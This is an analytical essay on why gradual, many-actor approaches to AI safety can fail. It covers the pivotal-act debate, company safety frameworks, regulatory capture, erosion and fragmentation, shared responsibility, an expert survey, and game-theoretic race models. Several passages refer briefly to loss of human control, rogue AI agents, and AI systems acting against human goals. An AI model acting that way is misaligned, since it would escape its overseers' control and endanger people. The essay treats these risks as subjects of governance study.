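# How gradual collective approaches to AI risk fail: capture, erosion and fragmentation

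## What collective routes to AI safety are, and what counts as their failure

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. The harms range from fraud and cyberattacks, which already happen, to a loss of human control over systems more capable than people, which some researchers think could end in extinction. Much of the worry is about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. No single body governs them. Company policies, national and state laws, government testing institutes and international agreements each address some of the risks, and most of these arrangements date from 2023 or later.

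A collective route to AI safety is a large change toward safety that many institutions bring about piece by piece, with no single actor imposing it. Many people hope that these pieces will improve over time and together provide enough safety. Such routes can fail in several ways, but people sometimes report a failure when something milder has happened, so the terms need defining first.

### One actor or many

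The idea of a collective route to AI safety developed through debate with its opposite, the "pivotal act". Researchers in AI alignment, who try to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, use this term for a single action that settles, or nearly settles, the outcome in humanity's favour. *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of the field, requires the action to make a large positive difference a billion years later. It compares the future to dealing cards until an ace appears, where a red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a catastrophe. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 10% to 90% is pivotal, while one that raises it from 50% to 51% is very welcome but doesn't qualify. The definition is deliberately narrow so that researchers can't pass off easy, marginal work as decisive. But nearly everything a collective route produces resembles the 51%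 card, and the definition gives little help in judging what many such small improvements might achieve together.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, made the best-known case that only a pivotal act can work. He argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that the chips that run AI (GPUs) are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others can too. If the powerful actors all hold back, they only postpone the deadline, unless hardware and software progress stops completely worldwide. He concluded that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across the board) must use it to stop everyone else. His stock example is "burn all GPUs", which he does not advocate but uses to show roughly how much power the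 job would take. He also thinks no gentle version exists, because anything powerful enough to do the job would be too powerful to be safe.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had criticized this kind of plan two months earlier in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He accepted that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets every project run, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But he denied that the first developer must therefore attack the rest. He argued that even intending to do so causes harm. A company with that plan has to hire people who can tolerate sabotage, and such people will distrust outsiders and, as the company grows, one another. Staff move between companies, so rivals will hear of the plan, fear for their property and even their physical safety, and race harder. A company could instead show influential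 outsiders alarming capabilities as they appear, and let those outsiders help to regulate. Critch thought humanity should have emergency means of disabling machines that run an out-of-control AI, and objected only to AI companies planning them.

Critch's second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), called the alternative a "pivotal process", which is another name for a collective route. He gave the example of an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet is far more secure and a network of devices stands ready to emit electromagnetic pulses that disable any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. If one institution imposed this system on the world, that would be a pivotal act. Building it would be a pivotal process, even with identical hardware, if several states and companies each supplied a part, with some designing the emitters and others installing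 them in their own jurisdictions.

Critch thought the distributed version was safer because it changes the world piecemeal rather than all at once. He also thought it was more practical, because nobody alarms others by planning to remake the world alone, and no company has to fill its offices with people who think like "villains". He conceded that an outcome is usually harder to reach through many actors, that this one involves "a ton of coordination problems", and that humanity might not solve them.

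Yudkowsky replied in a comment under the essay, asking who would run the emitters and monitor every computer, and what violence countries would face if they refused. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are. He added that nobody could judge whether Critch's proposal was less frightening until Critch gave more detail.

The reply weakens the example more than the distinction. A network that destroys equipment on suspicion requires coercion no matter who builds it, but most parts of a collective route are nothing like that. Yudkowsky's point about deadlines is harder to set aside, since a process can be harmless at every step and still finish too late. A commenter under Critch's first essay saw a different crux, writing that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan" and that people who favour unilateral action mostly do so because they doubt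 that anyone can persuade governments or the United Nations to act. On this view, the dispute over strategy depends on how institutions behave when they do try to act, a question on which there is evidence.

Positions have also moved since 2022. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) argued that harm to whole societies, including extinction, could come from sources other than a single misaligned system. If so, one decisive act against one rogue system could leave other dangers in place. Researchers at Yudkowsky's own institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), proposed a coalition of states led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The coalition would restrict large training runs and dangerous research, with heavy verification because the parties do not trust each other. This approach is much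 less finely targeted than a gradual accumulation of rules, and the researchers admit that the political will does not yet exist.

### What the route consists of today

The first part comes from companies, which publish safety frameworks. In these documents, a developer sets out which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The first ones appeared in September 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that the frameworks have "weak teeth" and found that they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent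 audits or a clear statement of who decides.

Some laws now build on these documents. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) explains that a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act requires developers that sign it to maintain a framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and justify any material change within thirty days. A company that edits its own framework may therefore be changing what a regulator can hold it to. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and also covers incident reports and protection for employees who raise concerns, according to the trade-information site eTrade for all. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, but the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026, while China has separate measures for generative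 services, labelling, human-like chatbots and agents.

Governments also run institutes that test models or write standards for them. The UK AI Security Institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier systems, and its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An international network of these institutes runs joint tests. Outside government, the nonprofit METR measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, and the Future of Life Institute assesses company practices.

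Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023. A United Nations scientific panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, the first UN dialogue on AI governance met in Geneva, and 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and Albania's signature a month later brought the Council of Europe's count of signatories to 21.

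These arrangements are a lot to have built in three years, but they are stronger on writing rules than on checking whether the rules are followed. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed the readiness of 24 countries from public information. It found most of them relatively well prepared on institutions and organisation, but weaker on technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

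### The ways it can fail

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that governance failure "need not mean institutional collapse". Protection can fall even while every institute keeps its staff and every framework remains published. Most of the failures that matter here are of this kind.

Regulatory capture is a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. It can happen without bribery, for example if a legislature drops an audit requirement because the only engineers it consulted work for the companies facing the audit. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) lists expertise, agenda-setting and the movement of staff between regulators and industry as common channels of influence. It also repeats the economist George Stigler's point that firms with a lot at stake in a rule have more reason to influence it than consumers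 who each have little at stake.

Erosion is the gradual weakening, delay or removal of a safety rule after its adoption. Zhu compared successive versions of safety frameworks and found that 75% of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Competition is often suspected as a cause, since a developer that keeps a burdensome rule while its rivals drop theirs may fall behind. Game theorists have formalized this argument.

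Fragmentation means that different jurisdictions govern the same AI developers by different rules, or by none, without coordination. As a small example, California requires some developers to publish their frameworks, but federal law does not. One proposed remedy is preemption, in which a national law or order overrides state or provincial laws on the same subject. In the United States, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. President Trump later signed an order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws, as the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* recounts. Preemption can end fragmentation but cause erosion if the national government removes state rules without replacing them.

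The problem of many hands arises when so many people contribute to a harm that none of them can fairly be held responsible for it. For example, one company trains a model, a second adapts it, a hospital installs it, and a nurse follows its bad advice. AI agents can lengthen this chain because, as *No One to Blame* (2026) points out, they can start sub-agents.

When international forums decide by consensus, a decision passes only if no participant objects. This typically produces a lowest-common-denominator agreement, one no stronger than the least willing participant would accept. For example, if forty states negotiate a duty to test models and one objects, the final text might only "encourage" testing. Cooperation can also stop during a geopolitical crisis. Two governments' institutes might stop exchanging test results after a military clash unrelated to AI.

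Decoupling is a gap between an organisation's formal rules and what it does in practice. For example, a developer's framework may require tests before release, but the developer releases the model while the tests are still running.

These failures reinforce one another. Capture can cause erosion directly, and fragmentation can make capture easier, because a company can concentrate on the most lenient regulator and then threaten to leave the stricter jurisdictions. Uneven uptake of rules creates what *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) calls "regulatory havens". Fragmentation can also divide responsibility among too many regulators. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a trap that "multiplies regulators until no one is accountable". A weak international agreement causes further fragmentation by leaving each state to write its own rules.

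Fragmentation can also limit capture and erosion. Where several authorities regulate the same company, an industry that has captured one of them still faces the others, and a developer that needs access to a strict market may follow that market's rules everywhere. Whether fragmentation weakens or strengthens safety rules depends largely on whether developers can avoid the strict jurisdiction. A single strong regulator also carries risks. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* warns that a powerful coordinator could turn safety reporting into surveillance, or punish companies that fall out of political favour.

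### Three tests for a claim of failure

Bad news about AI safety is not always news of a collective route failing. A claim of failure should survive three questions.

A rule or a cooperation must have existed before it can count as having failed. Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI, clearly meets this test because it was in force until the Trump administration revoked it. A comprehensive federal AI law does not, because Congress has never passed one. Neither does the US–China agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, because nobody has signed it. Capture may help explain why a rule was never adopted, which deserves study but is a different finding from the loss of a rule that people relied on.

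Whether a change reduced protection depends on what developers had to do, or actually did, before and after it, and wording is an unreliable guide to that. A commitment that disappears from a safety framework may have moved to a companion document, so Zhu records relocation separately from removal. The American testing institute lost the word "safety" from its name when the government reshaped it into CAISI. The new name is some evidence of political priorities but very little evidence of how many models the institute tests or how well. Repealing a rule that everyone ignored also reduces protection less than it appears to.

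It can be hard to tell whether the named cause was responsible for a change, or whether the change was a reasonable correction or the result of something else. The EU's AI Act is an example. The Act places duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring. In December 2025 the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its *2026 outlook artificial intelligence* (2025), reported that the European Commission was considering a delay "amid industry pressure and readiness concerns". The EU agreed to one in May 2026. According to the compliance vendor SpeakUp, stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2027, and AI inside regulated products until August 2028. People will therefore go without the Act's protection for longer than the law had promised. If lobbying produced the delay, it is a case of capture leading to erosion. It may also, or instead, have corrected an unrealistic timetable, if companies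 and authorities could not have been ready in time.

To tell the explanations for the delay apart, it would help to know whether officials raised the problem before companies did, and whether the delay matched the time needed for the missing preparation. The package also softened a duty to ensure that staff understand AI and gave broad exemptions to AI in machinery, and a shortage of time does not obviously explain either change.

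## Conceptual argument and expert survey: who is responsible when many contribute

If the EU's delay to its AI Act leads to harm, it will be hard to say who was at fault, since companies, officials and legislators could each blame the others. Political theorists and philosophers have studied this problem since 1980, mostly with governments and large companies in mind. Their arguments clarify what would have to be true for responsibility to disappear, but they can't establish how often that happens in practice.

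### The problem of many hands

The name comes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he observed that so many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions, in such different ways, that it is hard to assign moral responsibility to any of them. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both answers distort what responsibility means, and preferred to ask what each official had caused and chosen.

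Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She added that people treat software bugs as inevitable, blame the computer, and let companies own programs while disclaiming liability for them. Mark Bovens, writing on complex organisations in 1998, worried that each person's share of responsibility shrinks as the number of contributors grows.

Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors later defined the problem more strictly, in a definition quoted by the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*. They say the problem arises when it is reasonable to hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but not to hold any of its members responsible.

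That definition needs a collective that can bear responsibility. A company plausibly qualifies, since it has a board that makes decisions and money to pay damages. It is much less clear that "the AI industry and its regulators" does. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* argues that when an unorganised set of people fails to act, each person who didn't contribute is responsible, and no further entity is. If so, nobody is responsible when every member has a good excuse. A collective route to AI safety, which by definition has nobody in charge, looks more like an unorganised set than a company.

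What counts as a good excuse depends on the conditions for responsibility. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) sets out the standard account, on which a person is responsible for an outcome insofar as their act or omission caused it and they did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. Philosophers often add that the person must have done something wrong.

Each condition can fail for everyone at once. For causation, *Being implicated* describes a man trapped under a beam while three people, unaware of each other, hear him and walk past. Any two of them could have saved him, but one could not, so no single passer-by caused his death by walking on. Knowledge fails if each person has only one piece of the information and that piece looks harmless. Freedom fails if contracts or legal mandates stop each person from doing more. Nobody does wrong if everyone meets the standards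 of their own profession but those standards leave a gap.

Some philosophers doubt that responsibility often disappears when many people contribute to a harm. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call such conclusions "too quick" and blame them mainly on faulty method. Thompson's later article also narrows the problem, pointing out that even if nobody caused "the environmental harm from a massive oil spill", somebody did skip the usual precautions when drilling the well. He adds that an executive can be responsible without having foreseen which subordinate would neglect which procedure, because some kinds of fault are so common that any competent official should expect them.

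### A model release that five organisations checked

Suppose a developer releases a model, and a software company builds it into a tool for maintaining computer networks. A criminal group subscribes to the tool and uses it to shut down several hospitals' systems, and patients die. Five organisations had each checked something before the attack.

| Organisation | What it checked | What it left out |
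|---|---|---|
| Developer | The final model's hacking ability, without tools | The final model with tools |
| Outside evaluator | Hacking ability with tools, on a version six weeks older | The last six weeks of training |
| Government institute | Help with biological weapons | Hacking |
| Cloud host | The developer's identity and the security of the servers | What the model can do |
| Deployer (the software company) | Accuracy and leaks of customer data | Misuse by its own customers |

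The final model was dangerous only when it had tools, and nobody tested that combination.

The developer contributed directly to the deaths by releasing the model. It could have waited, even if a rival was about to launch. Its best excuse is ignorance, since neither its own tests nor the evaluator's found a problem. By Thompson's standard this excuse is weak, because a competent developer should know that late training can change what a model does. The developer might still say that it broke no rule, if neither the law nor its own safety framework required a test of the final model with tools, but this defence is weaker because the developer wrote the framework.

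The evaluator has a better defense. It could not test the final version because it never had it, and its report named the version it had tested. It contributed by reassuring people, and it did wrong only if it knew the developer was presenting the old results as covering the new model and said nothing.

The government institute worked within its mandate and had no power to block the release. Even if it had found the danger, the developer could have gone ahead, so it is doubtful that the institute's failure to find it caused anything. One could blame whoever wrote the mandate, but that adds still more contributors, including ministers, legislators and their advisers.

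The model could not have run without the cloud host's computers, but the electricity company's power was just as necessary. The host's contract barred it from reading its customers' traffic, and the host had no reason to suspect anything.

The deployer connected the model to the tools that made it dangerous and sold the result to criminals. It lacked the expertise to test for hacking and relied on the developer's safety report. If the developer stated plainly in that report that the final tests excluded tools, the deployer had the information it needed and ignored it.

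So in this example the developer, and probably the deployer, made specific mistakes, and each should answer for its own. But a skipped test seems minor compared with the deaths of hospital patients. Thompson sees this as the part of the problem that is hard to resolve. After investigators have assigned all the blame they fairly can, the harm still exceeds the sum of what individuals did. An organisation that expects to answer only for its own small omission has little reason to prepare for the disaster that several omissions could produce together.

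The example would have to change for everyone to have a full excuse. If the developer had tested the final model with tools, using the best method available, and the method had missed the danger, perhaps nobody would have done wrong. But the case would also start to look like an accident, and it would no longer be obvious that an institution had failed.

### Remedies, and what is wrong with them

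Strict liability makes an organisation pay for harm whether or not anyone can prove it was at fault. In the example, the hospitals could sue the developer without arguing about what it knew or which rules it followed. They would still have to prove that the developer caused the harm, and the deployer's role complicates that. A developer also can't pay more than it owns, so liability stops adding deterrence once the possible damage exceeds its assets. Thompson also warns that incentives work poorly when they are tied to outcomes that people could not reasonably believe they were responsible for.

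Joint liability would let the hospitals claim the whole sum from any contributor and leave the contributors to divide the cost among themselves. Victims would not have to work out who did what, but the rule would be somewhat unfair to a wealthy contributor that played a small part. Worse, it can penalise checking. An evaluator that agreed to ten days of tests might owe damages for the entire disaster, but would owe nothing if it had declined the work, so small nonprofit evaluators might reasonably decline.

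A company could instead name one senior officer who answers for every release. That person would at least have a reason to ask which version the evaluator had tested. Thompson is wary of relying on leaders in this way, because in politics "taking responsibility" has become a ritual. The leader usually suffers few consequences, and people stop looking for anyone else who contributed. An officer who can't delay a launch is little more than a scapegoat. Even if each of the five organisations had its own officer, none of them would be responsible for the gaps between organisations.

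Thompson's own remedy is to assign responsibility for preventing future failures. Investigators first separate individual errors from defects in an organisation's structure. Named overseers are then appointed solely to watch for those defects and to correct them or recommend changes. If the overseers neglect this job, it is clear whom to blame, even if many people contributed to the next failure.

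He draws the lesson from three disasters. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, several agencies shared oversight of drilling and none had overall authority. The main agency had to both promote and regulate the industry, and the government later split it into three. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to blame individuals and wrote of a "failure of imagination", so readers could not tell which offices needed redesigning.

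The closest parallel to AI evaluation is the rating of securities before the financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and this business brought in nearly half of Moody's revenue in the year before the collapse. An agency that gave honest bad ratings would lose its clients. The US Senate adopted a proposal for an independent board to assign an agency to each new security, but the final law left it out. An AI developer that picks its own evaluator creates a similar conflict of interest, and an independent board could assign evaluators instead.

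An obvious objection is that overseers add more people to a problem caused by too many people sharing responsibility. Somebody must also oversee the overseers, and Thompson admits that this regress has no logical end. He replies that people charged only with oversight, and with no interest in the outcome, are different from participants who are each partly responsible. That seems right within one country, but across borders it is harder to see who would appoint the overseers or how they would make a foreign developer comply.

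Adding checkers can also make things safer. If five checkers each miss a dangerous model 30% of the time, and their misses are independent, all five will miss it only about 0.2% of the time. But if each relies on the other four and gets careless, each might miss it 80% of the time. All five would then miss it 33% of the time, even with independent misses, which is slightly more often than one careful checker working alone. Game theorists model the temptation to leave a burdensome job to someone else as the volunteer's dilemma, and laboratory experiments have tested how people behave when they share responsibility. Independence matters at least as much as effort, because adding checkers with the same blind spot doesn't help catch the models that the others miss because of it.

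### Whom 272 experts hold responsible

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 AI risks, including "governance failure", which they defined as regulation and oversight that fail to keep pace with AI development and so cannot manage its risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answered anonymously in September 2025, then in October and November saw the whole panel's answers and unsigned comments and could revise their own answers. The three rounds were completed by 214 people. Experts rated only risks within their own fields, and 155 listed governance failure as one of these.

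The experts scored seven kinds of actor from 1 to 5 on how responsible each was for addressing a risk, and again on how vulnerable each was to it. Developers of general-purpose AI had a median responsibility score of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and governance actors scored similarly for most of them. Users and affected members of the public mostly scored 2 or 3 for responsibility, but 4 or 5 for vulnerability. Cloud and data providers had the lowest vulnerability scores.

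Experts were more pointed about governance failure itself. One wrote that AI firms that lobby against regulation should count as "far more responsible than they otherwise would be". Another thought that governance actors aren't vulnerable to governance failure, since they "just failed in their jobs". A third argued that developers are vulnerable too, because each developer's staff are exposed to other developers' recklessness.

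Some experts disagreed with the general pattern. On the risk of discrimination, one compared AI to a knife, arguing that if the law blames manufacturers for stabbings, they will make only blunt knives. The same expert saw no way to hold infrastructure providers responsible without giving up privacy. Another considered those providers highly responsible because they decide which tools for detecting bias are available and at what price.

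When asked who is responsible, the experts surveyed mostly name two kinds of actor, but each kind includes many separate actors. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, defines a governance actor as any entity that creates or enforces laws, regulations, standards or guidelines for AI. That definition covers every government and standards body, and a high score for the category does not assign a particular task to any of them. The outside evaluator in the hospital example does not clearly fit any of the seven categories.

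Saeri and colleagues describe two possible outcomes of shared responsibility, which match those in the arithmetic above. Several layers of protection can back each other up, or responsibility can be spread among so many parties that no one takes it. They add that the protections provided by developers and governments may weaken together, because competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage and also gives developers a reason to press governments for weaker rules.

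The study's 40% figure for governance failure comes from one anonymous expert, whose comment the researchers printed as an example. The expert put at 40% the chance that governance failure would lead to catastrophic harm within five years if governments and organisations added no new AI-specific safeguards. Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. The figure does not estimate how likely governance is to fail. The panel was less pessimistic on average, putting the chance of catastrophic harm at 14–17% for governance failure and for competitive dynamics, meaning races between developers or states. The expert reasoned that bad governance causes racing and unsafe deployment, so the 40% probably includes harm that other panellists counted under those headings.

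The panel's averages reflect experts' beliefs rather than observed frequencies. Specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The responsibility scores are hard to interpret because they combine who ought to act, who is able to act and who causes the harm. A high score for governments might reflect any of the three. Saeri and colleagues regard disagreement about responsibility as largely a matter of values, which more data would not resolve. Only nine panellists said they worked at a frontier AI company and twelve in government, so the panel was mostly assigning responsibility to other people.

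A companion study, *Unmitigated?*, partly answers whether those other people accept that responsibility. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of the same 24 risks. Companies in the roles that experts considered most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged that an AI system might act against human goals. Silence is weak evidence of neglect, since a company can manage a risk without mentioning it. The sample also excluded several leading developers because they were not yet listed.

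## Mathematical models: competition, waiting for others, and thresholds

Saeri and colleagues' point that competition weakens safety protections holds only under certain conditions. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, can work out those conditions. Their models of competition, waiting for others to act, and shared danger thresholds contain almost no data about real AI developers, and are mainly useful for identifying the assumptions behind claims that collective approaches fail.

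### Two developers and one costly rule

Suppose two AI developers each follow a safety rule that delays their products, such as a month of testing before every release. If both keep the rule, each earns 3. If both drop it, neither takes customers from the other and their products are more dangerous, so each earns 2. A developer that drops the rule alone takes customers from its rival and earns 4, while the rival earns 1.

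Each side does better by dropping the rule, whatever its rival does, since 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 1. Both therefore drop it and get 2, though each would get 3 if both kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Governments competing for AI investment may face the same dilemma when deciding whether to keep a strict law.

If the payoff from dropping the rule alone falls from 4 to 2.5, a developer whose rival keeps the rule does better to keep it too (3 against 2.5), but one whose rival drops it still does better to drop it (2 against 1). If p is the probability that the rival keeps the rule, the average payoff is 3p + 1(1 − p) from keeping it and 2.5p + 2(1 − p) from dropping it. Keeping it is at least as good when p is at least 2/3. This game is called a stag hunt, or assurance game. The rule can fail even though neither developer wants to drop it while the other keeps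 it, because each thinks the other might drop it.

An inspector who can prove that the rival still does its month of testing solves the stag hunt by raising p to nearly 1. The same proof doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that is sure its rival keeps the rule knows it will earn 4 by breaking it. The rule therefore needs a penalty. The fine has to exceed 1 if inspectors catch every violation, and 2 if they catch half.

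The rival can also do the punishing if the game goes on for long enough. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) analyses the simplest such arrangement, in which everyone keeps the rule until someone is caught breaking it, and then everyone drops it for good. Suppose a developer values next year's profit at a fraction δ of this year's, and inspectors catch a violation with probability ψ. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above, keeping the rule is worthwhile if ψδ/(1 − δ) is at least 1. If detection is certain, developers must value next year's profit at no less than half of this year's. If inspectors catch only one violation in ten, the minimum rises to about 91%, and a company that expects the race to end soon is unlikely to value future profit that highly.

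### Whether AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma

Dasdan diagnoses coordination failures by five conditions:

- There are several independent actors.
- Each can hold back or seek an advantage, and seeking it harms the others.
- Seeking an advantage pays whatever the others do.
- Everyone would be better off if all held back.
- Agreements to hold back are hard to enforce.

Together, the third and fourth conditions guarantee that the only equilibrium, meaning an outcome from which nobody gains by changing course alone, is the one where nobody holds back. Earlier versions of the paper also claimed that the conditions were necessary for this result in every game, and that the bad outcome would persist over time. In the corrected version of November 2026, Dasdan claims they are necessary only for identical actors and calls persistence a hypothesis.

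The correction matters because AI developers are not identical, and one that always gains from dropping the rule is enough to make both drop it. Suppose one of the two developers would earn 4 by dropping the rule alone and the other only 2.5. The first drops the rule. The second would have kept it if the first had, but now it would earn 1 by keeping the rule and 2 by dropping it, so it drops the rule too.

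Dasdan argues that AI development meets the conditions, but does not derive this from a model. AI governance gets the highest score on the paper's "Tragedy Index", 3,981 against 1,000 for climate change, but the index only combines Dasdan's own ratings of each condition. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the view that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing isn't in a country's own interest, even ignoring the harm to others, because racing increases various risks, brings smaller benefits than its advocates expect and makes opponents more likely to race.

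*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why the prospect of a catastrophe, however large, might not scare actors into restraint. If a disaster would hurt every actor equally, whoever deploys first, and an actor can't make it less likely by waiting, then that actor expects the same harm from it whether it waits or deploys, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect its choice. The size does matter if a careful developer would build a safer system than its rival, or if the rival would slow down in response to its waiting.

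Small changes in the assumed risk can also decide whether there is a dilemma. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always take the unsafe option earn 68 each if no disaster happens, while two who always play safe earn 59 each. Both players are therefore better off if both take the unsafe option, until the risk of losing everything passes about 13%.

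### A race where teams can cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Unlike in the two-developer game, where safety is all or nothing, each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Each team also has a capability, drawn at random from between 0 and μ. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

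Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning, instead of letting a rival win, is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The expected loss is ε/n, because the team already had a 1/n chance of winning and a win now carries ε more risk. Gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en). Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their enmity increases, and rises with μ, the importance of skill relative to corner-cutting.

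Teams that know only their own capability cut corners if they are weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader has to cut corners only if the second team is close behind. The formulas give the following chances of disaster for μ = 2, where the range of capabilities is twice the most a team can gain by giving up safety.

| Teams | Enmity | Capabilities unknown | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
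|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology or merging projects to achieve it. Having fewer teams usually reduces the risk too, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 4 and enmity 0.5, for example, the risk falls slightly from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

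The surprising result that information makes the race more dangerous relies on a strong assumption, that the team with the highest score is certain to win. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager added luck, so that a team with a lower score sometimes wins. When information is public, rivals who find that they are far apart feel less pressure to cut safety, while rivals who find that they are close cut it drastically. They recall that Albert Einstein said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. They found that public information is more dangerous than private information only if small leads nearly decide the race.

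### Races in which teams copy success

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which teams copy whichever strategy has been earning more rather than calculating their best choice as Armstrong's teams do. The race lasts many rounds, with a small income in each round and a large prize at the end. Unsafe teams avoid the cost of precautions and move s times as fast as safe ones (s now means relative speed), but they lose everything with probability p. Regulators may also catch them in any round, and they then earn nothing for that round.

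Suppose the final prize is large and close. Two safe teams each expect half of it. Two unsafe teams also expect half each, but s times sooner and with a probability p of getting nothing. Both teams therefore do better if both are safe than if both are unsafe, provided p is greater than 1 − 1/s. But an unsafe team takes the whole prize when it competes with a safe one, so unsafe behaviour spreads at higher risks too. Safe behaviour prevails only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s).

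If cutting corners makes a team 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, teams are careful without regulation. Between 0.33 and 0.78, they take risks although they would all do better by being safe, so regulation helps. Below 0.33, recklessness benefits the group as well, and Han and colleagues say that regulation would do harm. With more than two teams, the range in which regulation helps extends higher, because a single reckless team can win the race. If the prize is very distant, ordinary income matters more and teams tend to be safe, sometimes safer than their own interest requires.

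It would be a mistake to base policy directly on these numbers, because the model leaves out harm to bystanders. Han and colleagues count only the racing teams' benefits as social welfare, and in the extended version where a disaster spreads, it spreads only to other teams in the race. The model would therefore favour speed even at a 10% risk of killing many bystanders. Counting the bystanders' losses would lower the 0.33 limit, perhaps to nearly zero, but it would not make the teams any more careful, so regulation would help across a much wider range of risks.

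Whether regulation works also depends on the regulators' own incentives. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, added private regulators to a similar race and compared ways for a government to pay them. Paying a bounty for each unsafe company caught undermines itself, because companies behave well when they see that a regulator has invested in good tests, so the good regulator catches nobody and earns no bounty. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money if they miss something they should have found.

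### Slowing down together

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and leaders of rival companies backed the idea. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked whether two companies that care only about profit could slow down without government involvement. In their model, each company chooses its speed at every moment, from a full stop to a maximum. A safety threshold, representing alignment research or institutional preparedness, advances at a constant speed below that maximum. Once the more advanced company passes the threshold, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible, and its likelihood rises or stays the same as the gap widens.

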